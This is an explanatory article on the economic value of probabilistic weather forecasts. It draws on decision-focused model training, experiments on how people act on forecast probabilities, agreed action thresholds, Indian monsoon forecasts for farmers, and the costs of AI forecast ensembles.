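In the wind task, a farm promised one of ten levels of power or switched off, and paid a penalty for any shortfall. The two ensembles led to similar costs, with the machine-learning one's slightly lower. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because the farm's decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, with similar penalties for errors throughout. The CRPS also covers the whole range, so it is a reasonable guide for such a user.

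These results show that the ranking can reverse within one kind of decision, but the sizes of the differences are less certain. The 15% and 11% are the extremes across many combinations of threshold and r, in a single year, at a lead time when temperature forecasts have little skill left. Each ensemble was also judged against a different record of the weather, which may account for part of the difference.

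The cost gaps are harder to interpret than the costs. Raeth and Ludwig took the absolute gap for each forecast before averaging, so that large errors in opposite directions could not cancel. With this measure, even perfect probabilities leave a gap. An owner who rightly leaves the barrier open at a 4% risk expects to lose 40,000 and then loses either nothing or 1,000,000, an average gap of 76,800.

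### Training a forecast on the cost of decisions

Developers can use the cost of decisions to train forecasting models as well as to rank forecasts. Decision-focused training adjusts a model to reduce the cost of the resulting decisions, rather than only its forecast errors. The tailored point forecasts described earlier are one product of this approach.

In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) illustrates the appeal of judging a forecast by its decisions with a choice between two routes. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a number x between 0 and 8. That cost follows a curve in x, but the forecaster fits a straight line. The line with the smallest errors leads the driver to switch routes at x = 4, although the best point to switch is about x = 1. A line that fits the data much worse overall, but crosses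 a cost of 1 near x = 1, gives nearly perfect decisions.

Raeth and Ludwig (2026) apply the idea to models that generate samples, so that the user still gets a whole distribution. Each round of training has these steps:

1. The model generates 10 possible outcomes for a past case.
2. The program finds the action with the lowest average cost over those 10 outcomes.
3. It calculates what that action would have cost under the real outcome.
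4. It calculates an ordinary accuracy score for the 10 outcomes, which for a single quantity is the CRPS.
5. It combines the two as (1 − w) × accuracy score + w × decision cost, after scaling them to a similar size.
6. It works out how a small change in each generated outcome would alter the chosen action, and so the total, and adjusts the model to reduce the total.

The training mixture has to include the accuracy score as well as decision cost. In a test with artificial data, a model trained only on decision cost (w = 1) led to the right actions, but its distributions drifted to absurd values because the cost did not penalise them.

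One test of the method used six-hour-ahead wind forecasts for a North Sea wind farm, with a quadratic penalty for shortfalls. The expensive mistake is to miss wind strong enough to shut down the turbines, and such wind occurred in about 5% of cases. With w = 0.9, a diffusion model's decisions in and near those conditions cost 11% less than with ordinary training, and its accuracy score there improved by 12%. Its forecasts became slightly worse in the range where turbines run at full power, and the average cost over all conditions hardly changed.

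The flat average is the better measure of the benefit, because judging a forecast only on the days when strong winds came favours any model that predicts strong winds more often, whether or not it should. A second type of model, which generates its samples in one pass, was already good in strong winds and improved there consistently only under the heaviest penalty.

For frost in Berlin, where a quarter of observations were below freezing, costs also hardly changed. The one-pass model estimated its costs about 15% more accurately in the best case. The diffusion model had a cold bias that the new training did not correct, and its accuracy fell steadily as w rose. In the artificial test, the saving in decision cost shrank as the training data grew, and there was no saving at 12,800 examples.

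Liu's tutorial gives a reason for this pattern. Decision-focused training helps when the model is too simple to match reality, as with the straight line, because it puts the unavoidable errors where they do least harm. When the model is flexible enough, ordinary training can learn faster. A prediction that leads to the right route has no decision cost, so decision-focused training ignores how far that prediction was from the truth.

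### A battery in India

Ordinary training clearly outperformed decision-focused training in a recent test on electricity prices. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) simulated a battery on the Indian day-ahead market that buys power in each day's cheap periods and sells it in the expensive ones. The study compared five decision-focused models with three statistical forecasts and the simple average of those three, over 1,158 days from July 2023 to August 2026.

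The simple average did best, earning about 47,000 rupees a year more per megawatt of battery than the best decision-focused model. The difference was 0.7% of what a trader who knew all the prices would earn. The decision-focused model did beat an ordinary regression, one of the three statistical forecasts, so the test is stronger evidence for combining forecasts than against decision-focused training in general. The battery study by Peršak and Anjos, discussed earlier, found a gain from training on decisions but did not compare that approach with an average of several forecasts.

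Mukherjee and Panda also found that decision cost barely penalises a model for getting the overall price level wrong. A battery profits from the differences between prices, and adding the same amount to every price barely changes its best schedule. In the year used for tuning, one model's forecasts were about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour too high. When forecasts are too high, cutting those above the market's legal price cap down to the cap can remove the price differences that the battery's schedule depends on.

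For example, suppose the real prices are 5 and then 10, the cap is 10, and trading costs 4 in total. A forecast of 7 and then 14 has a difference of 7, which is more than the trading cost, so the battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. Cutting the forecast to the cap gives 7 and then 10. The difference is now 3, which is less than the trading cost, so the battery stays idle. The cut reduces the average squared error from 10 to 2, but it also reduces the profit from 1 to 0.

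Training for about 13 times as long removed most of the error in the price level. On the later test days, it made no real difference to three of the five models and made the other two worse, apparently because they had fitted the past decisions too closely. All five still did worse than the simple average.

### One user's forecast in another user's hands

Like a tailored point forecast, a full predictive distribution trained on one user's costs can serve other users badly. Suppose a model is trained for the barrier operator who pays 20,000 per closure and needs to know only which days have a flood risk above 2%. A model that gave all 120 risky days the same probability, about 8%, would serve that operator as well as the original forecasts. It would still be calibrated, because 10 floods occur on those days.

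| Cost of one closure | Original forecasts | Forecasts trained for the 20,000 operator |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 50,000 | 5.0 million | 6.0 million |
| 200,000 | 8.0 million | 10.0 million |

The user who pays 50,000 now closes on 100 days when it isn't worthwhile, and the user who pays 200,000 never closes.

Raeth and Ludwig's mixture reduces this problem, because the accuracy score keeps the rest of the distribution reasonably accurate. They suggest trying w at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and choosing the value that cuts decision cost most while keeping the loss of accuracy acceptable. Each user still needs a separate model.

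Shahroudi and colleagues note that a national weather service cannot foresee every use of its forecasts. It can still take its users into account, without tying the forecast to anyone's particular costs, by choosing a proper score that gives more weight to low thresholds, where most known users act.

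## How people decide when given probabilities

The estimates of forecast value so far assume a user who always takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Real users may misread a probability, distrust it or not know when to act on it. Crochemore, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *An Experiment on Risk-Based Decision-Making in Water Management Using Monthly Probabilistic Forecasts*, noted that various studies say river forecasts are potentially valuable, but few investigate how people use them.

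Experimenters can measure the difference by giving people the same decision with different versions of the same forecast. Most have used a form of the cost–loss problem, so it is easy to calculate how well an ideal user would do.

### Salting the roads

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, ran a computer game with 51 students at Pennsylvania State University. In each of three games, a student managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice for 30 nights. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night. Failing to salt before a freezing night cost between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week, so the best threshold for salting ranged from a 10% chance of frost on Wednesdays to 50% on Saturdays. Students received one dollar for every 1,000 tokens they had left in one randomly chosen game.

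All the students saw the same temperature forecasts, but some received more information about the likely error. The table shows the results in tokens, averaged over the three games.

| Information | Students | Expected profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecast only | 17 | 14,180 | 14,530 |
| Forecast and that night's standard error | 19 | 15,590 | 14,530 |
| Forecast, standard error and chance of freezing | 15 | 15,840 | 14,690 |

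Giving people the standard error, which measures the typical size of the forecast error, raised their expected profit by 10% and cut its variance by 31%. Also giving them the chance of freezing brought no further significant gain.

Actual profit hardly changed. Every student faced the same 90 nights of weather, so the luck of those nights did not average out across students. A real road manager who made the same improvement would have seen little or no gain in profit after three months.

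The game also left little room for improvement, because a student who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have made the same choice as an ideal user on 79 of the 90 nights. In *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts*, Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues (2012) also found that students at the University of Exeter made better decisions on average when they saw uncertainty information. Those who saw it in a graph answered faster than those who saw it in a table.

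### When students did worse than a fixed rule

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc used a longer version of the salting game in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 304 psychology students each made decisions for 120 nights and could win a few dollars. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freezing night cost $6,000, so salting minimised expected cost when the probability of freezing was above 16.7%.

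One group saw only a temperature forecast. A second also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw the same chance as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth received a computer's recommendation on whether to salt, based on the 16.7% threshold. Half the nights had ordinary forecast errors and half had errors twice as large.

The table gives the average expected cost per night for students who saw the ordinary forecasts first. The first two rows are benchmarks.

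| | Ordinary errors | Doubled errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal use of the probability | $924 | $1,000 |
| Salting every night | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Temperature and frequency | $1,013 | $1,320 |
| Temperature and percentage | $1,015 | $1,355 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $1,051 | $1,459 |
| Temperature only | $1,064 | $1,521 |

Showing students a percentage or a frequency cut their excess cost over the ideal by 32% to 39%. But in every group, the average student would have spent less by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. On the ordinary nights, the relative economic value of the forecasts was about 0.10 for an ideal user, −0.02 for students who saw the percentage and −0.08 for those who saw only the temperature.

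Most of the students seem to have set too high a threshold for salting. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. When the chance was between 10% and 16%, students who saw the percentage did better, salting needlessly 10% of the time instead of 30%. Of the 155 students who saw a percentage or a frequency, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Those who reported a percentage threshold put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the best value.

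Doubling the forecast errors made salting worthwhile every night. On a matched set of nights, students given a percentage or frequency salted 72% of the time when the errors doubled, up from 64%, while those given neither salted 58% of the time, down from 63%. LeClerc suggests that forecasts with probabilities seem less wrong when they miss. The advantage disappeared among students who saw the poor forecasts first. Their trust was lower from the start and did not fully recover when the forecasts improved.

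The recommendations were the most valuable information available, since a student who followed every one would have matched the ideal cost. Yet students who had them did not do significantly better than students who saw only the temperature. In a second experiment with 169 students, LeClerc explained either the arithmetic behind the recommendations or their long-run benefit, but neither explanation significantly lowered costs or raised trust.

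A third experiment, with 178 students, combined recommendations with probabilities. The average cost was $1,034 when the probabilities were shown as percentages and $1,054 when they were shown as frequencies, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. The costs with the combination are no lower than those of the students in the first experiment who saw probabilities alone, although LeClerc argues for the combination. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference abstract on the research, also reports no gain from adding recommendations to probabilities.

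### A flood gate at a conference

Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, tested a more expert audience. At a 2012 conference session on ensemble forecasting, 98 people played a 15-minute game in which they protected a town from river flooding. Opening a gate to flood nearby farmland cost 2,000 tokens, and a flood in the town cost 7,000, so players should have opened the gate when the chance of a flood exceeded 28.6%.

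The town flooded if the river rose above 3.9 metres. Participants played six rounds with a forecast level, an error range and a flood probability. They then played the same six cases in a different order, with only the forecast level in the first four rounds and an error range added in the last two. The table shows the four cases that appeared both with and without uncertainty information.

| Forecast level | Chance of flood | Opened the gate, with uncertainty information | Opened the gate, forecast level only |
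|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 m | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.71 m | 13% | 7% | 62% |
| 3.58 m | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 3.52 m | 24% | 45% | 10% |

The gate should have stayed shut in all four cases. Players who saw only the forecast level opened it more often as the level rose, even though the higher forecasts in these cases were more certain and so carried less risk.

In the second game, 72 of the 98 players finished with less money than in the first, and the average player lost 3,000 tokens more. About half of that difference was luck. When each case is weighted by its flood probability instead of by what happened, the players' choices had an expected cost of about 9,500 tokens in the first game and 10,900 in the second. An ideal user's choices would have had an expected cost of 8,600.

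The order of the games may account for some of the remaining difference. Everyone played with full uncertainty information first. The second game then began with a flood, and 72 of the 86 players who had kept the gate shut opened it in the next round, which was the 3.81-metre case. Ramos and colleagues also acknowledge that the players had no practice rounds and faced no real consequences. *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (Flood Forecasting Service, 2013) describes a similar game with 80 hydrologists, in which costs were also lower with probabilistic forecasts. That game used the same order, so it has the same weakness.

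### Selling wind power before a storm

Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022), in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, designed a game for the energy industry about an offshore wind farm that might shut down in very strong wind. Players sold either all or half of its output in advance. Selling everything earned 5,000 if the farm kept running and lost 5,000 if it shut down. Selling half earned 2,500 if it kept running and nothing if it shut down. Selling half therefore gave the higher expected income when the chance of a shutdown exceeded one in three.

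The 120 players first decided from single forecasts, then saw ensemble forecasts and confirmed or reversed each decision. The ensemble helped much more in some situations than in others. In one case the ensemble's range looked narrow, so players assumed no shutdown would happen and wrongly took the risk. Many players wanted to see a single best guess inside the range.

Möhrlen and colleagues point out that people often stick to a decision they have already made, so this design cannot measure how well they would have done with the ensemble alone. The game is therefore weaker evidence than the salting experiments. The researchers changed the design for the next game, outlined in IEA Wind Task 51's *Kick-off Meeting Workstream Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2022). Each player made 20 decisions with single forecasts and 20 with probabilistic ones, in random order, and received feedback after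 each decision.

### Understanding a probability and acting on it

Ken Mylne's review of this research for the Met Office, *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023), concludes that people understand probabilities and make better decisions with them, provided forecasters present them well. The journal *Weather* later published a peer-reviewed version, which the Met Office says brings together 25 years of research.

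Much of the 2023 review rests on a 2022 survey by Ripberger and colleagues, who identified 327 relevant studies. They state that nearly all studies favour probabilities over plain yes-or-no forecasts, but they cite 15 studies for this and count greater trust or better understanding, as well as better decisions, as favourable results. The evidence that people can understand probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that probabilities save them money.

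Mylne's advice on presentation is practical:

- Put a number beside any verbal description, because people interpret phrases such as "a good chance" very differently.
- Write "30% chance" instead of "30% probability", which puts some people off.
- Define the event precisely. Most people know what 30% means, but they may not know whether a 30% chance of rain refers to an hour, a day or a whole region.
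- Expect the recent trend to affect the response. A moderate risk worries people more if it has risen from low than if it has fallen from high.

In *Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs*, Ponzano, Joly and colleagues (2025) report that many users still struggle to apply probabilities. They work on forecasts for Météo-France, the French weather service. One of its commercial products shows the probability that temperature, rain, wind or snow will pass a level the customer chooses, up to 14 days ahead. In surveys, customers rarely used it or understood it well.

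The two conclusions are compatible, because the main difficulty customers reported was choosing the probability at which to act, not the complexity of the forecasts. Mylne's review covers the general public and leaves out services built for particular businesses. LeClerc's students had the same difficulty as the French customers, since they used the percentages but acted at the wrong probability. Ponzano and colleagues' evidence, mainly from internal surveys and interviews, helps explain the problem but does not show how many customers have it.

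The difficulty also varies by industry. Energy companies deal with the weather every day and tend to have more statistical expertise, so they make more use of probabilities. Road managers and transport operators, who respond mainly to rare extremes, tend to want a clear instruction to act or do nothing.

### Why organisations wait

An organisation without an agreed probability threshold for acting has to debate each forecast as it arrives. Someone has to decide whether a 10% chance of a flood justifies the expense of acting, often with little time and no estimate of the loss. The easiest choice is to wait for a more certain forecast, even when acting has the lower expected cost.

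Managers may also fear blame for false alarms. If the barrier operator closes at a 4% flood risk, no flood will come 24 times out of 25 on average. After 25 closures, at a total cost of 500,000, there is still a 36% chance that no flood has come. Anyone who then judges the operator by results alone will think the money was wasted, although each closure had a lower expected cost than leaving the barrier open.

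LeClerc and Joslyn also found that false alarms reduced trust and compliance among 354 students playing another version of the salting game, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

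Some organisations cannot use a distribution even if their staff want to. Möhrlen and colleagues write that the energy management systems that run power grids accept only single values, so a grid operator with a 50-member ensemble has to reduce it to one number before entering it. The permanent rule at Lake Mendocino also relies on single-value forecasts.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by deciding, before any event is forecast, what probability will trigger each action. It then has to debate the costs only once, and a manager who follows the rule can defend a false alarm as part of the plan.

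Aid agencies such as the Red Cross apply this idea to disasters through forecast-based financing. The agency and its donors agree on a trigger, and when a forecast reaches it, money is released before the flood or storm arrives. If the trigger is a 30% chance, up to seven in ten payments may be for disasters that never happen, and the donors accept this when they sign the agreement.

Météo-France developed such a scheme with the organisers of the Paris 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The scheme used the wet-bulb globe temperature, an index of heat stress that combines air temperature, humidity and radiant heat. A table called a risk matrix rated each combination of heat level and probability as "no risk", "caution" or "alert". The probability thresholds were 11%, 23% and 52%, or about 6, 12 and 27 members of ECMWF's 51-member ensemble. A severe outcome could therefore raise the risk level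 even when it was unlikely, and organisers remained free to choose their response.

Ponzano and colleagues tested the scheme on 12 August 2024, the hottest day of the year in Paris, when the index peaked at 29.5°C at one station, above the 28°C alert threshold. The matrix gave the correct risk level five days ahead, and that level did not change afterwards. The single forecasts were too low until the day before. The official forecasters also set the risk too low at first, partly because they were new to the tool and relied mainly on their usual models.

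This is one successful case, which Ponzano and colleagues chose because the day was so hot. It does not show how often the matrix gave false alarms. The Olympics had ended the day before, so the forecast could not have changed an Olympic event.

Their second tool, for frost in the vineyards of Bordeaux, includes costs. Interviews with three large wine estates in 2022 showed that the estates made most frost decisions within 24 hours, usually from single forecasts. For the tool, the researchers assumed a vineyard that earns €50,000 per hectare a year and loses 5% of that (€2,500) at 1°C, 10% (€5,000) at 0°C and 30% (€15,000) at −2°C.

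Dividing the cost of protection by the losses from frost would give the right thresholds only if the forecast probabilities were calibrated. The researchers instead used spring forecasts and temperatures from 2019 to 2023 to find the probability threshold that would have saved the most money at each frost level. The threshold was lower for severe frost and higher for cheaper wine, as the cost–loss ratio implies.

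Over five years at 20 weather stations, each standing in for a vineyard, never protecting against frost cost the most. Protecting when the forecast probability of frost passed a threshold cost less than acting on a single forecast, but more than acting on perfect forecasts would have. The estimated saving is probably somewhat too high, since the thresholds appear to come from the same five years as the test. No grower used the tool during those years. Ponzano and colleagues warn that growers may not see the benefit for some time because frosts are infrequent.

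### Who should choose the threshold

Many users want the forecaster to decide for them. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that the Corps needed "less data and more decision-level information". Mylne lists similar views among forecasters, including that customers want their decisions made for them. A forecaster can also apply a threshold consistently, while LeClerc's students set theirs far too high.

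The argument against this is that forecasters rarely know their users' costs. Möhrlen and colleagues quote the World Meteorological Organization's warning that a forecaster's best guess may not suit a user unless the forecaster fully understands the user's decision. LeClerc suggests that the students ignored the computer's recommendations partly because they reflected someone else's tolerance for risk. Residents often ignore official instructions too. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, about 40% of those under mandatory evacuation orders stayed, although officials had warned of "certain death".

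The user should normally choose, with help from the forecaster. Only the user can say what a loss would cost, and only the forecaster has the archive of past forecasts that shows how often events given a 10% chance actually happened. The Bordeaux tool combines both kinds of information. It also shows the benefit of protection on a six-level scale instead of telling the grower what to do, so a grower who knows that one slope is colder than the rest can act earlier there.

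Tailoring thresholds in this way is difficult for a service with thousands of customers. Ponzano and colleagues suggest either a website that gives users a threshold based on the losses they enter, or a few standard profiles with typical cost–loss ratios. The website would suit users better, but it assumes that they know their losses. Mylne, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Use Cases for Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, likewise argue that the best way to use an ensemble depends on the decision, the user's appetite for risk and their vulnerability to the weather.

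A public evacuation order cannot have a separate threshold for each household, so the authorities have to choose one for everyone. They can still publish the probability with the order, so that a family with a disabled relative or a house on low ground can leave earlier than required.

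## When probabilistic forecasts are worth their cost

Publishing a flood probability takes more work than publishing a plain warning. Someone has to run the ensemble, check its calibration and explain the result, and the user has to decide what to do with the number. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the price of the forecast, what the user already knows and what they could do differently.

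### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a general theorem about comparing sources of information. Applied to forecasts, it implies that a user who understands a probabilistic forecast never does worse with it, on average, than with a coarser message made from it. The user can always convert the probabilities into the coarser message and act on that, or use the extra detail to make a different decision. Murphy's result for the cost–loss model is a special case.

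A coarser message does no harm if it groups together only days on which the user would make the same decision. For example, the operator who pays 20,000 per closure would make the same decision on all 120 risky days, and therefore loses nothing by getting the same warning on each of them.

The theorem also works in the other direction. If one forecast is at least as useful as another to every possible user, the other must be a coarser or noisier version of it. When neither forecast is a version of the other, some users will prefer one and some the other. The invented barrier forecasts A and B, for example, suited different operators. So we usually cannot use the theorem to choose between two different models, or between one detailed simulation and many coarse ones.

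It also leaves out the price of the detailed forecast, the effort of using it and the chance that the user will misunderstand it. All three can outweigh the benefit. The average student in LeClerc's salting game, for example, would have done better to ignore the probabilities.

### The break-even calculation

Over the 1,000 days at the barrier, using the probabilities cut the total cost from 10.0 million to 2.4 million for the operator who pays 20,000 per closure. This saved 7.6 million, or 7,600 a day, so the forecast is worth having if buying and using it costs less than that.

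| Cost of one closure | Saving per day, compared with climatology | Compared with free warnings on 120 days | Compared with free warnings on 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7,600 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the forecast service, the software and an analyst's time together cost 1 million a year, or about 2,740 a day. For an operator who would otherwise rely on climatology, the forecast is worth buying if a closure costs between about 3,100 and 163,000. If a closure costs 500,000, even a free forecast would not be worth installing, because installation would cost something and the forecast would never change a decision.

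The last two columns assume that the operator already receives one of the two sets of free flood warnings described earlier, and ignores them when that is cheaper. In that case, no operator in the table should pay 2,740 a day for the probabilities. The operator who pays 20,000 per closure would gain at most 2,000 a day from them, and nothing if the free warnings already cover all 120 risky days. A supplier who quotes the saving over climatology to a customer with good free warnings overstates what the probabilities are worth to that customer.

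### Changing the action in time

A forecast has value only if it sometimes changes what the user does, so before buying, users can go through an archive of past forecasts and mark the days on which they would have acted differently. If there are none, they need no further test. For the operator who pays 20,000, there are 120 such days in 1,000. Acting differently saves an average of 20,000 on each of the 100 days with a 4% risk and 280,000 on each of the 20 days with a 30% risk, so nearly three-quarters of the value comes from 2% of the days. Users can also rule out a service without testing it if its price is above the expected value of perfect information, which is 9,800 a day for this operator.

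The forecast must also arrive while the user can still act. NSF Unidata, which distributes weather data to American universities, gives arrival times for two ensembles from NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service. Data from the AI-only ensemble start to arrive three to four hours after the forecast's start time and take about 40 minutes to transfer. Data from a larger ensemble, which also includes physics-based forecasts, start to arrive after six to seven hours. If closing the barrier takes six hours, the larger ensemble cannot help with a flood that peaks less than 12 hours after the start time.

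Other users have to decide weeks in advance. ECMWF intends its experimental six-week forecasts for such decisions in farming, energy supply and water management. For example, an accurate forecast for tomorrow does not help a farmer who has to buy seed this week for the weeks ahead.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent weekly probabilistic forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken and colleagues developed the forecasts and used Blackwell's theorem to decide what to send.

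Farmers need to know when continuous rain will begin, because a crop may fail if they plant after an early shower and a dry spell follows. Public forecasts gave them little help. India's weather service publishes a skilful forecast, weeks ahead, of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala in the far south, but that date correlates only weakly with the start of the rains in the rest of the country. Its forecasts of the monsoon's progress elsewhere covered only the next one to three days.

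The right response to a forecast depends on a farmer's circumstances, which the forecaster cannot see. A family that depends entirely on its crop may think a 30% chance of a false start too risky, while a neighbour with a job in town may plant. A farmer with irrigation or drought-tolerant seed can also take more risk. A forecaster who sent the message "the rains are not expected in the next two weeks" would be making the same choice for all of them. The team therefore sent probabilities, and used focus groups to find wording that farmers understood.

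Blackwell's theorem compares a forecast with a coarser version of itself, but an official forecast may leave out something a farmer already knows. Farmers who take such a forecast at face value can be worse off than they would be without it.

### What farmers already know

A climatological forecast of when the rains will start ignores the most important thing a farmer knows, which is whether they have already started. In one area of India at about 18°N, climatology gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June, but the chance is 42% if they have not started by that date.

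Both figures come from the same historical record, and together they imply that the rains had started by 26 June in about 79% of past years. If the rains have not started by then, only the other 21% or so of years are relevant, and 9 out of 21 is a little over 40%. Aitken and colleagues call this updated climatology the "evolving-expectations" model and use it to represent what a farmer believes without a forecast.

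Suppose an AI model gave a 25% chance for that week when the correct probability was 42%. The model would be much closer to the correct probability than static climatology, and would get a far better Brier score on average. But a farmer who trusted it would be less well informed, because the farmer's own estimate would have been close to 42% without it.

Comparisons with real AI models showed similar problems. The evolving-expectations model beat the raw probabilities from NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, because those probabilities were overconfident. After correction, NeuralGCM was still worse on some measures at longer lead times. Beyond one week, the AI models on their own did not meet the team's standard for sending a forecast to farmers.

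The issued forecasts blended NeuralGCM, ECMWF's AIFS and the evolving-expectations model, using a regression whose weights varied with lead time. Blending was necessary because the definition of the start of the rains excludes any wet spell followed by ten dry days within the next month. Forecasting the start 15 days ahead would therefore take a 45-day rain forecast, which is beyond the skill of current AI models. The blend instead gives more weight to an AI forecast of heavy rain at times of year when such rain has usually lasted.

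For 2000–2024, over lead times of up to four weeks, the blend improved on static climatology by 5–10% on the Brier score and by 20–25% on a related score that also accounts for how many weeks off a forecast was. One week ahead, its Brier score was about 25% better than static climatology's but only about 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's. The rest of the apparent gain came from knowing that the rains had not yet started, which farmers can see without a forecast.

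In 2025 the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, on 24 May, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The blend scored about 20% better than static climatology that year, mainly because climatology did badly in such an unusual season. The blend itself was about as accurate as usual.

These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the AI models and the blend's form partly by their results on the same data. In an earlier test period, 1965–1978, the gains were smaller, but the blend still beat the evolving-expectations model up to three weeks ahead. Timing was a bigger practical problem, because in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts in 2025, the rains had already started, by the definition meant for farmers, before the first message went out.

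### Measuring the benefit

Aitken and colleagues argue that sending the forecasts to randomly chosen farmers and comparing harvests cannot show in one season whether the forecasts helped, because all the farmers share the same weather.

Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of a dry spell that would cost each farmer 300, and a precaution that costs 50 would prevent the loss. Taking the precaution saves 40 on average (0.3 × 300 − 50). But in a trial run during a single season, farmers with forecasts would end up 50 worse off if there was no dry spell and 250 better off if there was one. Neither result is close to 40, and adding more farmers would not bring it closer. The trial would have to cover many seasons and regions.

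Average income can also be the wrong measure of a forecast's value to cautious farmers. A farmer who responds to a forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield may be better off even if average income falls, because the seed reduces losses in a drought.

Their alternative is to measure whether farmers change their decisions. If the probabilities are calibrated and take into account what farmers already know, a farmer who understands the forecast and changes a decision because of it makes a better choice on average. The expected number of farmers who change a decision in one season is therefore a minimum for the number who benefit, since others may benefit in years with a different forecast. Decisions also vary less than harvests, which depend on pests, soil and much else, so a trial needs fewer farmers to detect a change.

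The argument is convincing for a single season, but it depends on farmers understanding the forecast, and seeing a percentage sometimes led LeClerc's students to worse decisions. An evaluator who counts changed decisions should also test whether people understood the forecast. The count also doesn't show how much each farmer gained, so a ministry cannot calculate break-even from it alone. The team chose to forecast the start of the monsoon partly because earlier research had found that farmers change their plans in response. Their 2025 results measure the skill of the forecasts, not how the 38 million farmers responded.

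Their theory also assumes that one farmer's decision does not affect another's income. If millions of farmers responded to the same forecast by planting the same crop, its price could fall and reduce the gain.

### One detailed forecast or many coarse ones

For decades, computing was the main expense in producing probabilistic forecasts. Halving the distance between grid points in a physics-based model takes about eight times as much computing, because the map has four times as many points and the time steps are half as long. A weather centre could therefore spend the same budget on one detailed forecast or on eight forecasts at twice the grid spacing. The American comparison from 1999 showed that neither choice was best for everyone.

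Mylne's *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office* describes how the Met Office's ensembles moved to finer grids as computers improved. Its first regional ensemble, conceived in 2002, had 24 members on a 24-kilometre grid. By the London Olympics in 2012, its UK ensemble had 12 members on a 2.2-kilometre grid, fine enough to simulate storms directly.

In 2019 the Met Office increased its UK ensemble to 18 members by starting three new members every hour and combining those from the latest six hours. The older members start from slightly out-of-date information, but this drawback is small compared with the benefit of a much larger ensemble.

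The Met Office planned to switch to ensembles alone in 2026, with a 1.5-kilometre grid for the UK ensemble. ECMWF had already raised its ensemble to the resolution of its detailed single forecast, which removed the main reason for running the single one. Much of the British public relied on an ensemble even before this change, because the Met Office's website and app took their forecasts for 12 hours to four and a half days ahead only from the UK ensemble.

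### How AI changed the cost

Most of the cost of an AI weather model is in training, which happens once per version, so each extra ensemble member is cheap. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* states that one forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics chip. Google's *WeatherNext 2* gives a similar time on one of the company's own AI chips, compared with hours on a supercomputer for a physics-based model. At one minute each, 1,000 members take about 17 hours of chip time. If a chip cost 3 an hour to rent, the whole ensemble would cost about 50.

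Several organisations now run AI ensembles operationally.

| System | In operation from | Members | Grid spacing | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's AIFS ENS | July 2025 | 51 | 31 km | About 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based system |
| NOAA's AIGEFS | December 2025 | 31 | About 28 km | 9% of the computing of NOAA's physics-based ensemble |
| NOAA's HGEFS | December 2025 | 62 | About 28 km | Combines AIGEFS with the physics-based ensemble |
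| Google's WeatherNext 3 | 2026 | 64 | About 11 km near the surface | A new ensemble every hour |

ECMWF (2025) reported that its AI ensemble produces forecasts more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and is up to 20% better on many measures, including surface temperature. The physics-based ensemble uses a 9-kilometre grid, which has about 12 times as many points on each map, and simulates the ocean and land in more detail, so the energy use of the two systems is not quite comparable. ECMWF keeps both systems.

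*NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA's launch announcement reprinted by Ocean News, reports that a single 16-day AI forecast uses 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based equivalent and finishes in about 40 minutes. That is much longer than the one minute quoted by ECMWF and Google, probably because NOAA's figure includes preparing and writing out the results. The AI ensemble uses 9% of the computing of the physics-based ensemble, so NOAA could run about 11 AI ensembles, or some 340 members, with the same computing.

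NOAA instead combined its AI and physics-based ensembles into a 62-member mixture, which consistently beat both on most measures. Some of the gain may come from having twice as many members, but the two kinds of model also make different errors, which partly cancel. NOAA was still working on the AI ensemble's range of outcomes and the mixture's forecasts of hurricane strength, both of which matter to users who plan for extremes.

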